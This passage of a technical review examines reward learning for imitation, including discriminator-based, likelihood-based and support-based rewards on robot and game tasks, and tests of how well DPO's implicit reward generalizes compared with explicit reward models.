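Ovinnikov and Buhmann tried the penalty on four simulated walking and running robots. With GAIL and a learning algorithm that reuses old experience, the four-legged Ant scored 4,291 with the penalty and 2,163 without it, compared with 4,304 for the expert. The standard deviations were large, at 1,243 and 1,835. The penalty raised the average score in all 16 combinations of robot, learning algorithm and reward method, although a different regularizer did better in one of them. Results were mixed in a simpler navigation task. Ovinnikov and Buhmann did not plant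 an irrelevant feature or score held-out demonstrations in any of these tests, so the higher scores do not show that the discriminators stopped using such features.

### A study of more than 500,000 agents

Most experiments compare a few versions of a method on a few tasks, so a small implementation detail can decide the outcome. To avoid this, Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents while randomly varying over 50 design choices. In five of the ten tasks, a simulated body had to walk or run. In the other five, a robot hand turned a pen, opened a door or hammered a nail. The door and hammer tasks each counted twice, once with demonstrations by a trained agent and once with demonstrations by a person.

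Each agent learned from every twentieth step of 11 demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues measured its true return ten times during training and averaged the results, so agents that learned faster scored higher. For each design choice, they reported the 95th percentile of these scores, which is roughly the score to expect from trying 13 random configurations and keeping the best.

The study found signs of overfitting to the demonstrations. Mixing expert data into the agent's stored experience, which often helps when the true reward is known, helped very little here. On the humanoid robot, performance dropped significantly even with only one expert step for every 256 of the agent's own. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the discriminator rewards the expert steps too highly, but they didn't test this with held-out demonstrations.

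Human demonstrations needed more regularization, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates than synthetic ones, which suggests that a person's habits are easier to overfit to. Spectral normalization worked best overall, though standard regularizers often did about as well as those designed for adversarial training. On the four easiest tasks, agents did very well without any regularization. This is compatible with the results from TRAIL, because these agents worked from measurements such as joint angles, while TRAIL's worked from images that contained irrelevant objects.

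The best reward formula also depended on whether the demonstrations were synthetic or human. AIRL's log-ratio did best with synthetic demonstrations, and GAIL's −log(1 − D) did best with human ones. Giving the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states helped in most tasks with synthetic demonstrations but hurt performance in those with human demonstrations.

Orsini and colleagues suggest that support mismatch explains this result. The human demonstrators could stop when they considered the task finished, but the agent always had to act for 200 steps, so it inevitably reached some states that the demonstrators never did. In those states, an exact log-ratio reward is minus infinity, while GAIL's reward is zero. The comparison covers only two tasks, but it gives reason to doubt conclusions that rest on synthetic demonstrations alone.

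### Accurate discriminators and unsuccessful agents

A discriminator's accuracy is a poor guide to how useful its reward is. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, trained a seven-billion-parameter robot model to put an object on a plate, using recordings of a more capable teacher model. A discriminator that saw the robot's state and actions soon distinguished teacher from student with almost 99.8% accuracy, but the student's success rate fell from 26.2% before this training to 25.4% after it. Weakening the discriminator to between 70% and 80% accuracy didn't help either.

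A later version, whose discriminator saw only eight joint positions, reached 68.8% success, and 76.6% after further training with more updates. The change of inputs can't explain this gain by itself, because success had stayed at 26.2% with the same inputs and a lower learning rate for the robot model. In another run, replacing the reward with random numbers produced a temporary peak of 42% during training, so a short-lived rise is poor evidence that an agent is learning from its discriminator.

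Joint positions also don't show where the object and the plate are. In one episode, the robot put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away. The best version had the object on the plate at some point in 76.6% of episodes, but the object was there at the end in only 58.6%. As Zhu and Wang point out, the reward measures resemblance to the teacher, and similar joint positions can occur with different outcomes.

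In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) examined what a discriminator had learned about Klask, a table game in which each player hits a ball with a magnetic peg. They took expert validation data and changed only the distance between peg and ball. The logit fell steadily from 0.09 to 0.00 as the distance grew, so the discriminator had correctly learned that experts stay near the ball. But its output D fell only from 0.52 to 0.50, so GAIL's formula would give a reward of 0.74 for a step next to the ball and 0.69 for a step far away.

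The agent played poorly and mostly drifted toward the center of the board. Sohm and colleagues don't conclude that the narrow range caused this, because the discriminator might have used speed to tell the agent from the expert. The expert never moved its peg faster than 0.2 meters per second, while the agent almost always moved at its limit of 1 meter per second. Neither of these 2026 papers compares scores on training and held-out demonstrations, so they can't show whether the discriminators memorized anything.

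Some agents learn a task and then lose the skill. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) show a simulated humanoid that learned to walk from a discriminator's reward. Its performance fluctuated widely, however, and had deteriorated after 16 million training samples. They attribute such failures to a reward that changes with every update of the discriminator. This fits the account by Żołna and colleagues, in which an agent's progress makes its reward less informative, but a changing reward could also harm performance without any irrelevant features.

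### How the sign of the reward changes behavior

At the same log-ratio, the three common reward formulas pay very different amounts:

| Log-ratio | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.13 | −2.13 | −2 |
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.13 | −0.13 | 2 |

With GAIL's formula, every additional step adds to the total reward, however little it resembles the expert. Suppose an episode ends after 1,000 steps or when a walking robot falls. A robot that shuffles along for all 1,000 steps at a log-ratio of −2 receives 127, while one that walks exactly like the expert for 100 steps and then falls receives 69. If the reward is log D instead, every step subtracts from the total, so a robot can score higher by falling early. Walking like the expert for 1,000 steps gives a total of −693, whereas taking ten steps at a log-ratio of −2 and then falling gives −21.

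In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much an agent can learn from the reward's sign alone. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so every step earned a reward of 0.69 and the demonstrations had no influence. On Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's return and did better than behavioral cloning.

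A positive reward does harm when the task is to finish quickly. In an example by Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, again to 2, and only then to the goal. We can calculate what a perfect discriminator would pay:

1. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps in both data sets, so D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.69.
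2. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10.
3. The expert never steps back from 2 to 1, so D and the reward are both 0.
4. If each later step counts 1% less than the one before, the direct route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44.

The discriminator's output is exactly right at every step, yet the detour yields more reward. The same problem occurred with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible. An agent using GAIL's reward formula and 600 human demonstrations failed completely.

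Five of the ten tasks in the study by Orsini and colleagues can end early because the robot falls or drops the pen. On these tasks, the reward −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas, but the advantage disappeared when the reward's sign was corrected for. Part of GAIL's apparent success on such tasks therefore came from a bonus for keeping the episode going.

### The absorbing-state fix

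The bias arises because programs usually assign zero reward to everything after an episode ends. Ending the episode is therefore a bad outcome when all other rewards are positive and a good one when they are negative. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but it has a similar problem early in training, when the discriminator easily recognizes the agent. Most rewards are then negative, so the agent can do best by ending the episode soon.

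Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator decide what an ending is worth. When an episode ends, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave. They add this state to both the expert's and the agent's data, marked by an extra input, and the discriminator scores it like any other. If r is the learned reward for the absorbing state and γ is the discount factor, ending the episode is worth

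γr/(1 − γ)

in addition to the reward for the last step. With γ at 0.99 and r at 0.69, this comes to about 69.

If the expert never falls, the absorbing state appears only in the agent's data and its reward under GAIL's formula is close to zero, so falling remains unattractive. If the expert finishes quickly, the absorbing state is common in the demonstrations and has a high reward, so the agent has a reason to finish. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned from the same kind of human demonstrations to reach the block.

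The fix is inconvenient in practice because it turns a task of limited length into an endless one and requires extra code around each simulator, as *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out. It also corrects only the value of ending an episode, so it doesn't help when a discriminator relies on gripper color or memorized positions.

### A search for better formulas

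Chirra and colleagues searched for a better formula automatically. They started with four known ones and had a language model combine and modify them as short pieces of code. Each of 200 candidates served as the reward for training an agent on a simplified version of the arcade game Space Invaders. The search kept the formulas whose agents behaved most like the expert. For a log-ratio x, the winner was

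r(x) = 0.5 · σ(x) · (tanh(x) + 1),

which equals σ(x) · σ(2x). It pays 0.002 at a log-ratio of −2, 0.25 at 0 and 0.86 at 2.

On the game used for the search, the new formula produced normalized returns 12.5% higher than GAIL's formula. It also did better on average in other games and on simulated robots. Across five regularization settings for the discriminator, it did better than GAIL's formula in three and worse in two, including the setting with no regularization.

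To find the reason, Chirra and colleagues examined the log-ratios that occurred during training. Many lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching to about −2, where the agent acted almost at random. Near −2, GAIL's formula gives a reward of 0.13, which is 18% of its reward for matching the expert, while the discovered formula gives less than 1% of its reward for matching. When they replaced the discovered formula with σ(2x) or σ(x), which give more reward for near-random behavior, performance fell, most of all with σ(x).

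This supports their explanation, though the formulas also differ in steepness. The discovered formula is never negative, so it still rewards longer episodes. This may explain part of its advantage over AIRL's formula in the games, where episodes vary in length. The robot episodes all had 1,000 steps, which rules out that effect.

### Ratios to a pooled data set

The contrast set often includes more than the agent's current behavior. Kostrikov and colleagues train their discriminator on everything the agent has done so far, so the agent needs much less practice. Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2021) object in *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* that this changes the objective, so theory no longer guarantees that the agent will match the expert. The approach still works well in experiments, and Orsini and colleagues found that the largest stores of old behavior gave the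 best results.

Offline methods train the agent only on existing recordings, because practice on a real robot can be slow and cause wear. They compare the expert's data with a pool of recordings of mixed quality. One family of methods estimates a weight for each recorded state-action pair, equal to its probability under the desired policy divided by its probability in the pool. The final policy imitates the recordings according to these weights. The pool must cover everything the desired policy would do, because a good action that nobody recorded can't receive any weight.

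Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, apply the idea to two experts, one fast but sometimes unsafe and the other safe but slow:

1. One discriminator estimates the ratio of the fast expert's data to the pool, and another the ratio of the safe expert's data to the pool.
2. A cutoff on the second ratio, set so that about 1% of the safe demonstrations fall below it, decides which actions count as safe.
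3. The method calculates the weights that bring the policy as close as possible to the fast expert without using actions below the cutoff.
4. The policy imitates the pool with these weights.

The pool includes both experts' demonstrations, so neither ratio involves a division by zero. If the fast expert supplied 10 of 114 recordings of equal length, the first ratio could never exceed 11.4. Because of the cutoff, the safe expert's data determines only whether an action is allowed. An allowed action that the safe expert took rarely is as acceptable as one it took all the time, so the policy doesn't have to copy the safe expert's slowness. However, the policy still imitates the fast expert and has no other standard of good performance.

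On 38 simulated tasks, the method met the safety limit in 31 and had the best return among the safe methods in 19, counting ties. Seo and colleagues trained a real wheeled robot on 114 human-driven runs, including 10 fast and 10 cautious ones. It reached its goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle and took 17 seconds on average. A policy cloned from the cautious runs succeeded in eight trials and took 36 seconds.

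They also prove that an ideal version of the policy would, with high probability, never enter an unsafe region. The proof requires the discriminator's error to be small for every state-action pair. The policy they trained can produce any action, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The method also needs behavior that both experts share. It performed poorly when it had only two safe demonstrations, and when no more than 5% of the fast demonstrations were also safe.

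## Robot-control and game experiments with likelihood and support rewards

Researchers can also fit a reward to expert demonstrations alone. Such a reward stays fixed while the agent learns, and it can't pick up accidental differences between the agent's data and the expert's, such as gripper color, as a discriminator does. But it has no examples of bad behavior, so it can only score how closely something resembles the demonstrations. Agents trained this way often reach expert level, but in several tests the scores depended more on whether the images were familiar than on whether the behavior was good.

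### VIPER step by step

VIPER, the video-likelihood reward of Escontrela and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Collect videos of an expert. For simulated walking and balancing tasks, these were the best 50 of 1,000 episodes by an agent that had trained on the true reward.
2. Train an encoder that compresses each frame into a grid of 64 or 256 codes from a fixed vocabulary.
3. Train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next frame's codes from the preceding frames. Then freeze it.
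4. After each of the agent's actions, add up the log-probabilities of the new frame's codes. The sum is the likelihood reward.
5. Add an exploration bonus. One version pays the agent for reaching situations in which several learned models of the environment disagree about what comes next.
6. Train the agent on the total with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

The VIPER experiments covered 28 tasks and gave the agents no true reward. On 15 tasks with simulated bodies, the agents came close to expert level. In seven Atari games, they approached the score of an agent trained on the true reward. On six robot-arm tasks from the RLBench benchmark, they did better than such an agent, because the true reward there arrives only after a long series of correct actions.

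VIPER also outperformed adversarial motion priors (AMP), which takes its reward from a discriminator. AMP did far worse when one discriminator covered all tasks than when each task had its own. Escontrela and colleagues suspect that the shared discriminator labeled every frame of the current task as the agent's, which leaves the agent without a useful signal.

The comparison between VIPER and AMP doesn't isolate the effect of likelihood. AMP's discriminator scores the current observation without the frames before it, and only VIPER's reward included an exploration bonus. When Escontrela and colleagues removed the bonus, the behavior of VIPER's agents collapsed.

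### Still scenes and scoreboards

On RLBench, the video model at first gave high likelihood to videos in which nothing happened, and the trained robots rarely moved. Escontrela and colleagues think this was partly because the simulator records frames in quick succession and the expert's arm accelerates slowly, so neighboring frames look almost the same. Training and scoring on every fourth frame helped.

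Suppose that the expert's arm looks unchanged from one frame to the next 90% of the time, and that the model uses no other information. A still step then earns a reward of log 0.9, or −0.11 nats, and a moving step earns log 0.1, or −2.30. Over 100 steps, a robot that never moves gets −10.5 nats, while one that moves ten times, like the expert, gets −32.5. As in the coin example, the most probable sequence is not a typical one. If the steps are independent, the arm looks unchanged over four frames 66% of the time. Skipping frames therefore narrows the gap between the rewards for a still step and a moving one from 2.2 nats to 0.65, but the reward for a still step remains higher.

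A longer history also helps because experts don't stand still for long, so a model given many earlier frames can assign a low likelihood to a long pause. In VIPER's tests, longer histories improved performance up to a point. When Escontrela and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simpler network that couldn't predict more than a few steps ahead, agents often settled into a fixed pose.

Some video models don't favor still scenes. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, which predicts hidden parts of a clip in an internal representation instead of in pixels. The paper compared short windows from 192 videos of physical events with still versions made by repeating one frame from the window. For about 84% of windows, the prediction error was no higher than the average for the still versions. But darkening a whole clip or shifting its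 colors lowered the error, although neither makes the motion more plausible. The model's encoder also had access to the frames the model was supposed to predict, so the result may not carry over to next-frame likelihoods.

*SPAR* (2026) uses the comparison with still frames as a reward for training video generators. It makes two still clips from each generated video, one repeating the first frame and the other repeating the middle frame. The reward is the average prediction error of the still clips minus that of the video. A motionless video therefore gets a reward of about zero, and darkening the picture doesn't raise the reward if it lowers both errors equally.

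VIPER had a different problem in the Atari game Pong, where the expert videos contained only games in which the opponent's score was zero. During training, the agent's play became more erratic as soon as the opponent scored a point. A good player plays much the same after conceding a point, but the new digit on the scoreboard makes every frame unfamiliar and the reward noisier. Masking the scoreboard made the learned policies more stable and improved performance.

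Escontrela and colleagues warn that an encoder with too few codes may remove important details, such as the ball in the game Breakout. In that case, the likelihood can't depend on where the ball is.

### New robots and new colors

One of VIPER's tests had a robot arm handle a saucepan, a task that the training videos never showed with that arm. The videos covered 30 tasks with that arm and 23 with another type, with 20 tasks in common. The model still gave expert videos of the saucepan task a higher likelihood than random movements, and an agent learned the task from its reward. This is evidence of some generalization, but it is a single case, and the model had trained on many videos of that arm.

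A change in appearance alone can cause problems for likelihood rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) gave agents expert videos in which the simulated body was orange, while the agents' own bodies were gray. In three further tasks, the agent's body was thicker than the expert's. Their method, XIPER, translates each of the agent's frames into the look of the expert videos, then scores the translated frames with a VIPER-style model. The translation network needs only frames from 50 episodes of random behavior in each setting.

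XIPER earned higher true returns than plain VIPER and two adversarial methods on most of the 11 tasks. The gray body has the same abilities as the orange one, so the color tasks test whether a reward gives high scores to good behavior in unfamiliar pictures. VIPER needed the translation to do this. The translation corrects only the picture, so an agent still has to move like the expert to score well.

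### Diffusion Reward

*Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared VIPER's scores for expert videos from the training set, new expert videos, and videos in which the robot took 25% of its actions at random. The new expert videos scored clearly lower than the training videos, although both showed optimal behavior. The results are averages over seven tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, and the training set also contained seven Meta-World tasks, so the new videos probably showed tasks from the training set. Part of the gap may therefore be memorization, as with the held-out demonstrations that discriminators scored as the agent's.

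Their own reward doesn't score the frame that follows. It measures how varied the model's predictions are:

1. Train a video diffusion model on expert videos. Such a model generates a frame by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps.
2. Give the model the agent's last two frames and let it generate a prediction of the next one.
3. Estimate the log-probability of that prediction under the model itself. Averaged over many predictions, this is the negative of the conditional entropy, which is high when the model considers many different frames possible.
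4. Standardize the result with its average and spread on the expert videos.
5. Add a bonus for novel observations and the task's own success signal.

Suppose the model gives frame A a probability of 90% and frame B 10%. The likelihood reward is −0.11 nats if A follows and −2.30 if B does. The entropy reward is −0.33 either way, so an unusual but reasonable move gets the same reward at that step as the expected one. If the move leads somewhere unlike the expert videos, the predictions become more varied and later rewards fall.

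Low diversity among a model's predictions is a measure of familiarity. Huang and colleagues found that predictions varied much less after sequences the model had trained on than after unfamiliar ones. The average visual distance between predictions was 0.017 for expert videos from the training set, 0.037 when a quarter of the actions were random, and 0.060 when all were. Diversity also depends on how predictable a situation is. Where the expert goes left or right equally often, a perfect model has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Where the expert has only one option, the entropy is zero, so the agent receives a higher reward there even if both situations are equally good.

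On ten tasks with robot grippers and hands, Diffusion Reward beat the best competing method by 38% on one benchmark and 35% on the other. All methods also received the success signal. VIPER did worse than both AMP and the novelty bonus alone, although it had beaten AMP in the original paper. Huang and colleagues attribute this to VIPER's log-likelihoods, which vary widely in size and can outweigh the bonus. Standardizing them helped, but VIPER still trailed Diffusion Reward.

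Several details suggest that the gain comes only partly from a better measure of quality. Huang and colleagues gave the novelty bonus a weight of 0.95 and the entropy reward 0.05 in nine of the ten tasks, and much lower weights for the bonus led to significantly worse results. Removing the randomness from generation also hurt performance, so noise in the reward seems to help agents explore. Removing the success signal sharply reduced performance on a nail-hammering task but improved it on a door-opening task.

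The paper includes one of the few tests on tasks without demonstrations. On 15 new Meta-World tasks, expert-like behavior earned more reward than random behavior, but by a smaller margin than on the training tasks. Agents then trained with the frozen reward on five new tasks and did much better than agents trained with only the novelty bonus and the success signal. On three more tasks, Diffusion Reward beat VIPER in most cases. The learned reward therefore helped on tasks absent from the training videos, but many such tasks begin with the same movements, such as reaching for an object. This may explain why, in a related test, a discriminator trained on closing a door gave fair results for opening a drawer.

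### Scoring the movement instead of the fit

More recent methods often use a video model to predict what success should look like, then compare the agent's behavior with that prediction. *TeViR* (2025) derives its reward from a model that generates videos from text. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines similarity to generated videos with a reward for approaching a goal image.

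Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, tested whether this makes a difference when the underlying network stays the same. They trained the network on successful demonstrations to predict how the scene's internal representation should change over the next half second. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the actual and predicted changes, multiplied by a factor m, minus 0.3 × (1 − m). The factor m is 1 if the two changes are equally large and ½ if one is twice the other. A perfect match scores 1, moving half the expected distance in the right direction scores 0.35, and standing still when the model predicts movement scores about −0.3.

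Zhang and colleagues scored 234 successful and 166 failed runs of a real robot in two ways, and counted how often a failed run scored worse than a successful one. With the comparison of movements, the failed run scored worse in 95% of pairs. With denoising energy, which measures how well the same network explains what happened, it scored worse in only 46%, slightly below chance. Within single tasks, the denoising-energy figure averaged 27%, so failed runs usually scored better than successful ones. This may be partly because a stalled robot is easy to predict, but they did not test this.

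Both figures may partly reflect who controlled the robot, because people recorded 200 of the 234 successful runs, while a trained policy produced all the failures.

The training results don't have this problem. In simulation, agents trained with this reward learned to close a drawer and a microwave almost perfectly, while agents trained with Robo-Dopamine, a model that estimates task progress, learned neither task. On four real-world tasks, robots trained on recordings labeled with the new reward succeeded in 34.5% of 200 trials, compared with 28% for the best competing reward and 17% for plain imitation.

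In one recorded example, the reward fell when the robot missed its grasp and rose again when it corrected itself. The prediction starts from the robot's current situation, so an agent can earn reward for getting back on course even if no expert made the same mistake. But the highest reward still goes to the movement the model expects from the demonstrations. A faster movement or a different route would score lower, even if it worked better.

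### Random expert distillation

A support reward depends only on whether the expert might do something, regardless of how often. Ideally, it is 1 for everything in the expert's support and 0 for everything else. In the mug example, carrying and sliding would both get 1 and dropping would get 0, whereas a likelihood reward is higher for carrying than for sliding because the expert carries the mug more often.

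Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, estimate the support with two networks:

1. Give the first network random weights and never train it. It turns each state-action pair into a list of meaningless numbers.
2. Train the second network to reproduce these numbers, using only the expert's state-action pairs.
3. Measure its squared copying error L on each of the agent's pairs.
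4. Pay the agent exp(−σL), with σ set so that the expert's own pairs mostly earn close to 1.

The second network learns to copy the first only where it has data, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar pair. A powerful enough network could learn to copy the first everywhere, which would make the reward 1 for any behavior, but this did not happen in the experiments.

With four complete demonstrations per task, agents matched or beat GAIL on four of five simulated robots, allowing for the large spread in GAIL's results. On two of the five robots, the agents needed to start from a policy cloned from the expert.

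The method also learned to drive from one human demonstration. The car covered an average distance of 4,825 before hitting an obstacle, compared with 795 for GAIL and 7,485 for the full track. Part of the lead over GAIL may come from an extra penalty, which GAIL did not have, for ending an episode far from the expert's data. The reward was near zero in collisions and near-collisions because the human driver had avoided them. The unfamiliar behavior was also bad in these cases, but a skillful swerve back from a near-collision would be just as unfamiliar and would receive as little reward.

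Wang and colleagues describe another limit, which arises when the expert acts partly at random. The expert's support may then include every possible action, in which case the reward becomes the same everywhere with unlimited data. For the same reason, an expert's occasional blunders would receive the same reward as its best moves.

### Sparse demonstrations

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020), in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that random expert distillation fails when demonstrations are sparse. They kept only every twentieth step, which left 200 state-action pairs for most of the robots. They then multiplied the support reward by a discriminator's output, D. The discriminator's reward thus counts only where the expert data support it. The table shows true returns, with complete demonstrations only in the second column:

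| Robot | Support reward, complete | Support reward, sparse | GAIL, sparse | D alone, sparse | Support × D, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,626 | 1,057 | 3,827 | 3,811 | 3,812 |
| Reacher | −10.4 | −9.1 | −9.1 | −8.3 | −7.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,072 | −0.2 | 4,605 | 4,510 | 4,632 |
| Walker2d | 4,481 | 2,373 | 5,295 | 5,388 | 5,439 |
| Ant | 3,553 | 1,006 | 1,013 | 3,413 | 4,176 |
| Humanoid | not tested | 6,012 | 8,781 | 10,133 | 10,590 |

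The support reward did much worse with sparse data than with complete demonstrations on four of the five robots with both results. It did about as well with either on the fifth, a simple arm called Reacher. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the earlier scores with complete demonstrations also relied on a cloned starting policy, so sparse data may not explain the whole drop. Combining the support reward with GAIL worked at least about as well as GAIL alone everywhere. On Ant, however, most of the improvement came from replacing GAIL's reward formula with D, the discriminator's output, which can't exceed 1. The support reward added less.

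The clearest benefit of the support reward was consistency. On Humanoid, the standard deviation between runs fell from 1,859 with D alone to 52 with the combination, because the robot stopped occasionally falling over. In a moon-landing game without automatic endings, the combination also reduced GAIL's tendency to hover near the goal and collect reward, by giving more reward for switching off the engines on the ground, as the human expert did. However, all the methods still alternated between hovering and landing during training.

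### Modeling the agent's behavior as well

A support reward is close to zero everywhere if the agent starts far from the expert, so the agent can't tell which changes are improvements. Li, Huang and Su (2025), in *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning*, address this by adding a second copying network, which trains on the agent's own behavior. If b_E is a behavior's unfamiliarity under the expert data and b_A its unfamiliarity under the agent's data, the reward is proportional to

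0.2 · b_A − 0.8 · b_E.

The first term rewards the agent for trying something new, and the second rewards it for staying close to the expert. The agent's data serve as a contrast set, much as in a density ratio.

The unfamiliarity b combines the copying error with an estimate of how often a behavior occurred. To get this estimate, the method uses five random networks instead of one, and at each training step the copying network is trained to match one of them chosen at random. Suppose there are only two random networks, which output +1 and −1 for some behavior. If the behavior occurs n times in the data, the best copy is the average of n coin flips between +1 and −1, and the expected square of that average is 1/n. Li and colleagues use the square root of this estimate, which is about 0.5 for a behavior that occurred four times and 0.1 for one that occurred 100 times.

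This makes the reward depend on frequency again. Once the agent matches the expert, b_A and b_E are roughly equal and the reward is proportional to −0.6 · b, so common expert behaviors still get a higher reward than rare ones. An exact log-ratio would give them all the same reward.

On six Meta-World tasks, the method succeeded in 81% to 99% of trials, compared with 12% to 79% for an adversarial method that also plans with a learned model of the environment. Each task had 100 demonstrations, but when Li and colleagues tried fewer on two of the tasks, five were enough for expert-level performance. On a humanoid walking task, the 2020 combination of support reward and discriminator learned nothing, while the new method came close to the expert. The two methods also differ in other ways. For example, the new method computes its reward from the learned model's internal representation. The same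 reward computed from raw observations failed on high-dimensional tasks.

Li and colleagues also replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones, which can push it into states that the expert never visited. Performance on two running tasks fell only slightly below expert level. The reward can therefore guide an agent back to familiar behavior after a disturbance, but the test did not include a better way of running that the expert never used.

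## Language-model experiments on log-ratio rewards

If DPO recovered the raters' reward exactly, its implicit reward would rank new responses as well as any explicit reward model. To test this, researchers train a DPO model and an explicit reward model on the same preference pairs, then compare how accurately they rank the responses in unseen pairs. The implicit reward is about as accurate in some of these tests, but it depends more on the exact words of a response.

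### Two rewards from the same pairs

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained three language models with two or seven billion parameters on three sets of preference pairs, one set at a time. They then tested each reward on held-out pairs from the same set and on pairs from five other sets.

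On held-out pairs from the same set, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of comparisons, so neither had an advantage. On the other sets, the explicit model was more accurate in more than 90% of comparisons. Across five shifted settings, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

Two of these settings each changed only one thing. In one, the rewards were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then tested on summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts stayed the same but the responses came from a different model, Llama 3 8B. The implicit reward did worse in both.

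A small loss of accuracy can matter when a reward guides further training. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, ordinary DPO raised a two-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. The model then went through two more rounds of DPO on its own new responses, labeled by either the explicit or the implicit reward. Its win rate rose to 13.9% with the explicit reward's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit reward's.

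*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, reports similar results for finished models. The implicit reward of an eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model ranked 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Explicit reward models of similar size ranked 62% to 70% correctly. However, the implicit and explicit reward models were trained on different data, so the gap may have little to do with the type of reward.

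### Reworded responses and new domains

In 2025, Razin and colleagues asked which kinds of change cause the loss. They trained both rewards from each of six Gemma, Qwen and Llama language models with one to eight billion parameters. The training sets were UltraFeedback, which contains general chat, and RewardMATH, which contains math solutions.

The tests were of three kinds. The first used new pairs from the training source. The second kept the subject but changed the wording. For chat, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish, and for math the pairs came from another collection of problems. The third changed the domain, for example from chat to math and code. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

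| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Changed wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | New domain | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Math | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Math | Changed wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Math | New domain | 50.5 | 51.7 |

On math, the implicit reward was almost perfect on problems from its own source and close to guessing on others, while the explicit reward lost no accuracy. The chat results are less clear, because rewording lowered the explicit reward's accuracy more (8.7 points) than the implicit reward's (4.4 points). But the implicit reward was already ten points behind on unaltered responses. Razin and colleagues attribute this gap to wording, since even new pairs from the same source express familiar content in different words. Lin and colleagues had found no such gap, perhaps because they used different models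 and training settings.

A second collection of math problems also differs in more than wording, so a smaller experiment provides a cleaner test, using prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four preferred responses that expressed agreement and four rejected ones that expressed disagreement, trained both rewards on them, and then tested paraphrases. Both rewards ranked the original responses perfectly, even for new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the implicit reward consistently scored reworded disagreement above reworded agreement.

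### Why a synonym can lose reward

The explanation lies in how one training step changes the reward of a response outside the training pair. Razin and colleagues analyze this with the model's internal representations held fixed. An explicit reward is the dot product of a learned vector with the response's representation h. One step on a training pair changes the reward of a new response in proportion to

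h(new) · [h(preferred) − h(rejected)].

The words matter only through the representations. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a paraphrase of the preferred response usually gains reward too.

For the implicit reward, suppose a model can answer only Yes, Sure, No or Never, each with a probability of 25%. A training pair prefers Yes to No. The update raises the logit of Yes, the raw score behind its probability, and lowers the logit of No by the same amount. If that amount is 1, the result with β at 1 is:

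| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25% | 53% | 0.76 |
| Sure | 25% | 20% | −0.24 |
| Never | 25% | 20% | −0.24 |
| No | 25% | 7% | −1.24 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes", but its reward has fallen because the probabilities must add up to one. It also has the same reward as "Never". Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and fixed representations, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, however well the representations capture meaning.

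In longer responses, a paraphrase can end up on the wrong side. The change in reward is then a sum over all pairs of one token from the new response and one from the training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two tokens' contexts by a coefficient, which has three parts:

1. It starts at 1 if the two tokens are identical and at 0 if they differ.
2. Subtract the probability of each token in the other's context.
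3. Add the overlap of the two next-token distributions, which is the sum of the products of their probabilities.

Suppose two synonyms each have a probability of 40% in both contexts, and a third word has 20%. The overlap is 0.36. The coefficient is 0.56 if both responses use the same synonym and −0.44 if they use different ones. A word that would have fitted equally well in the preferred response therefore loses reward. The signs reverse for the rejected response, so its paraphrases can gain reward.

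Real training also changes the representations. The experiments did not hold them fixed, but the results still matched the prediction. The analysis does not explain why the implicit reward did ten points better when it moved from chat to math and code.

### Hamiltonian cycles and other explanations

An older explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model must learn a harder task. It is also a language model, so raising the reward of correct answers means making it more likely to write them. An explicit reward model only has to check answers, which is often easier than producing them.

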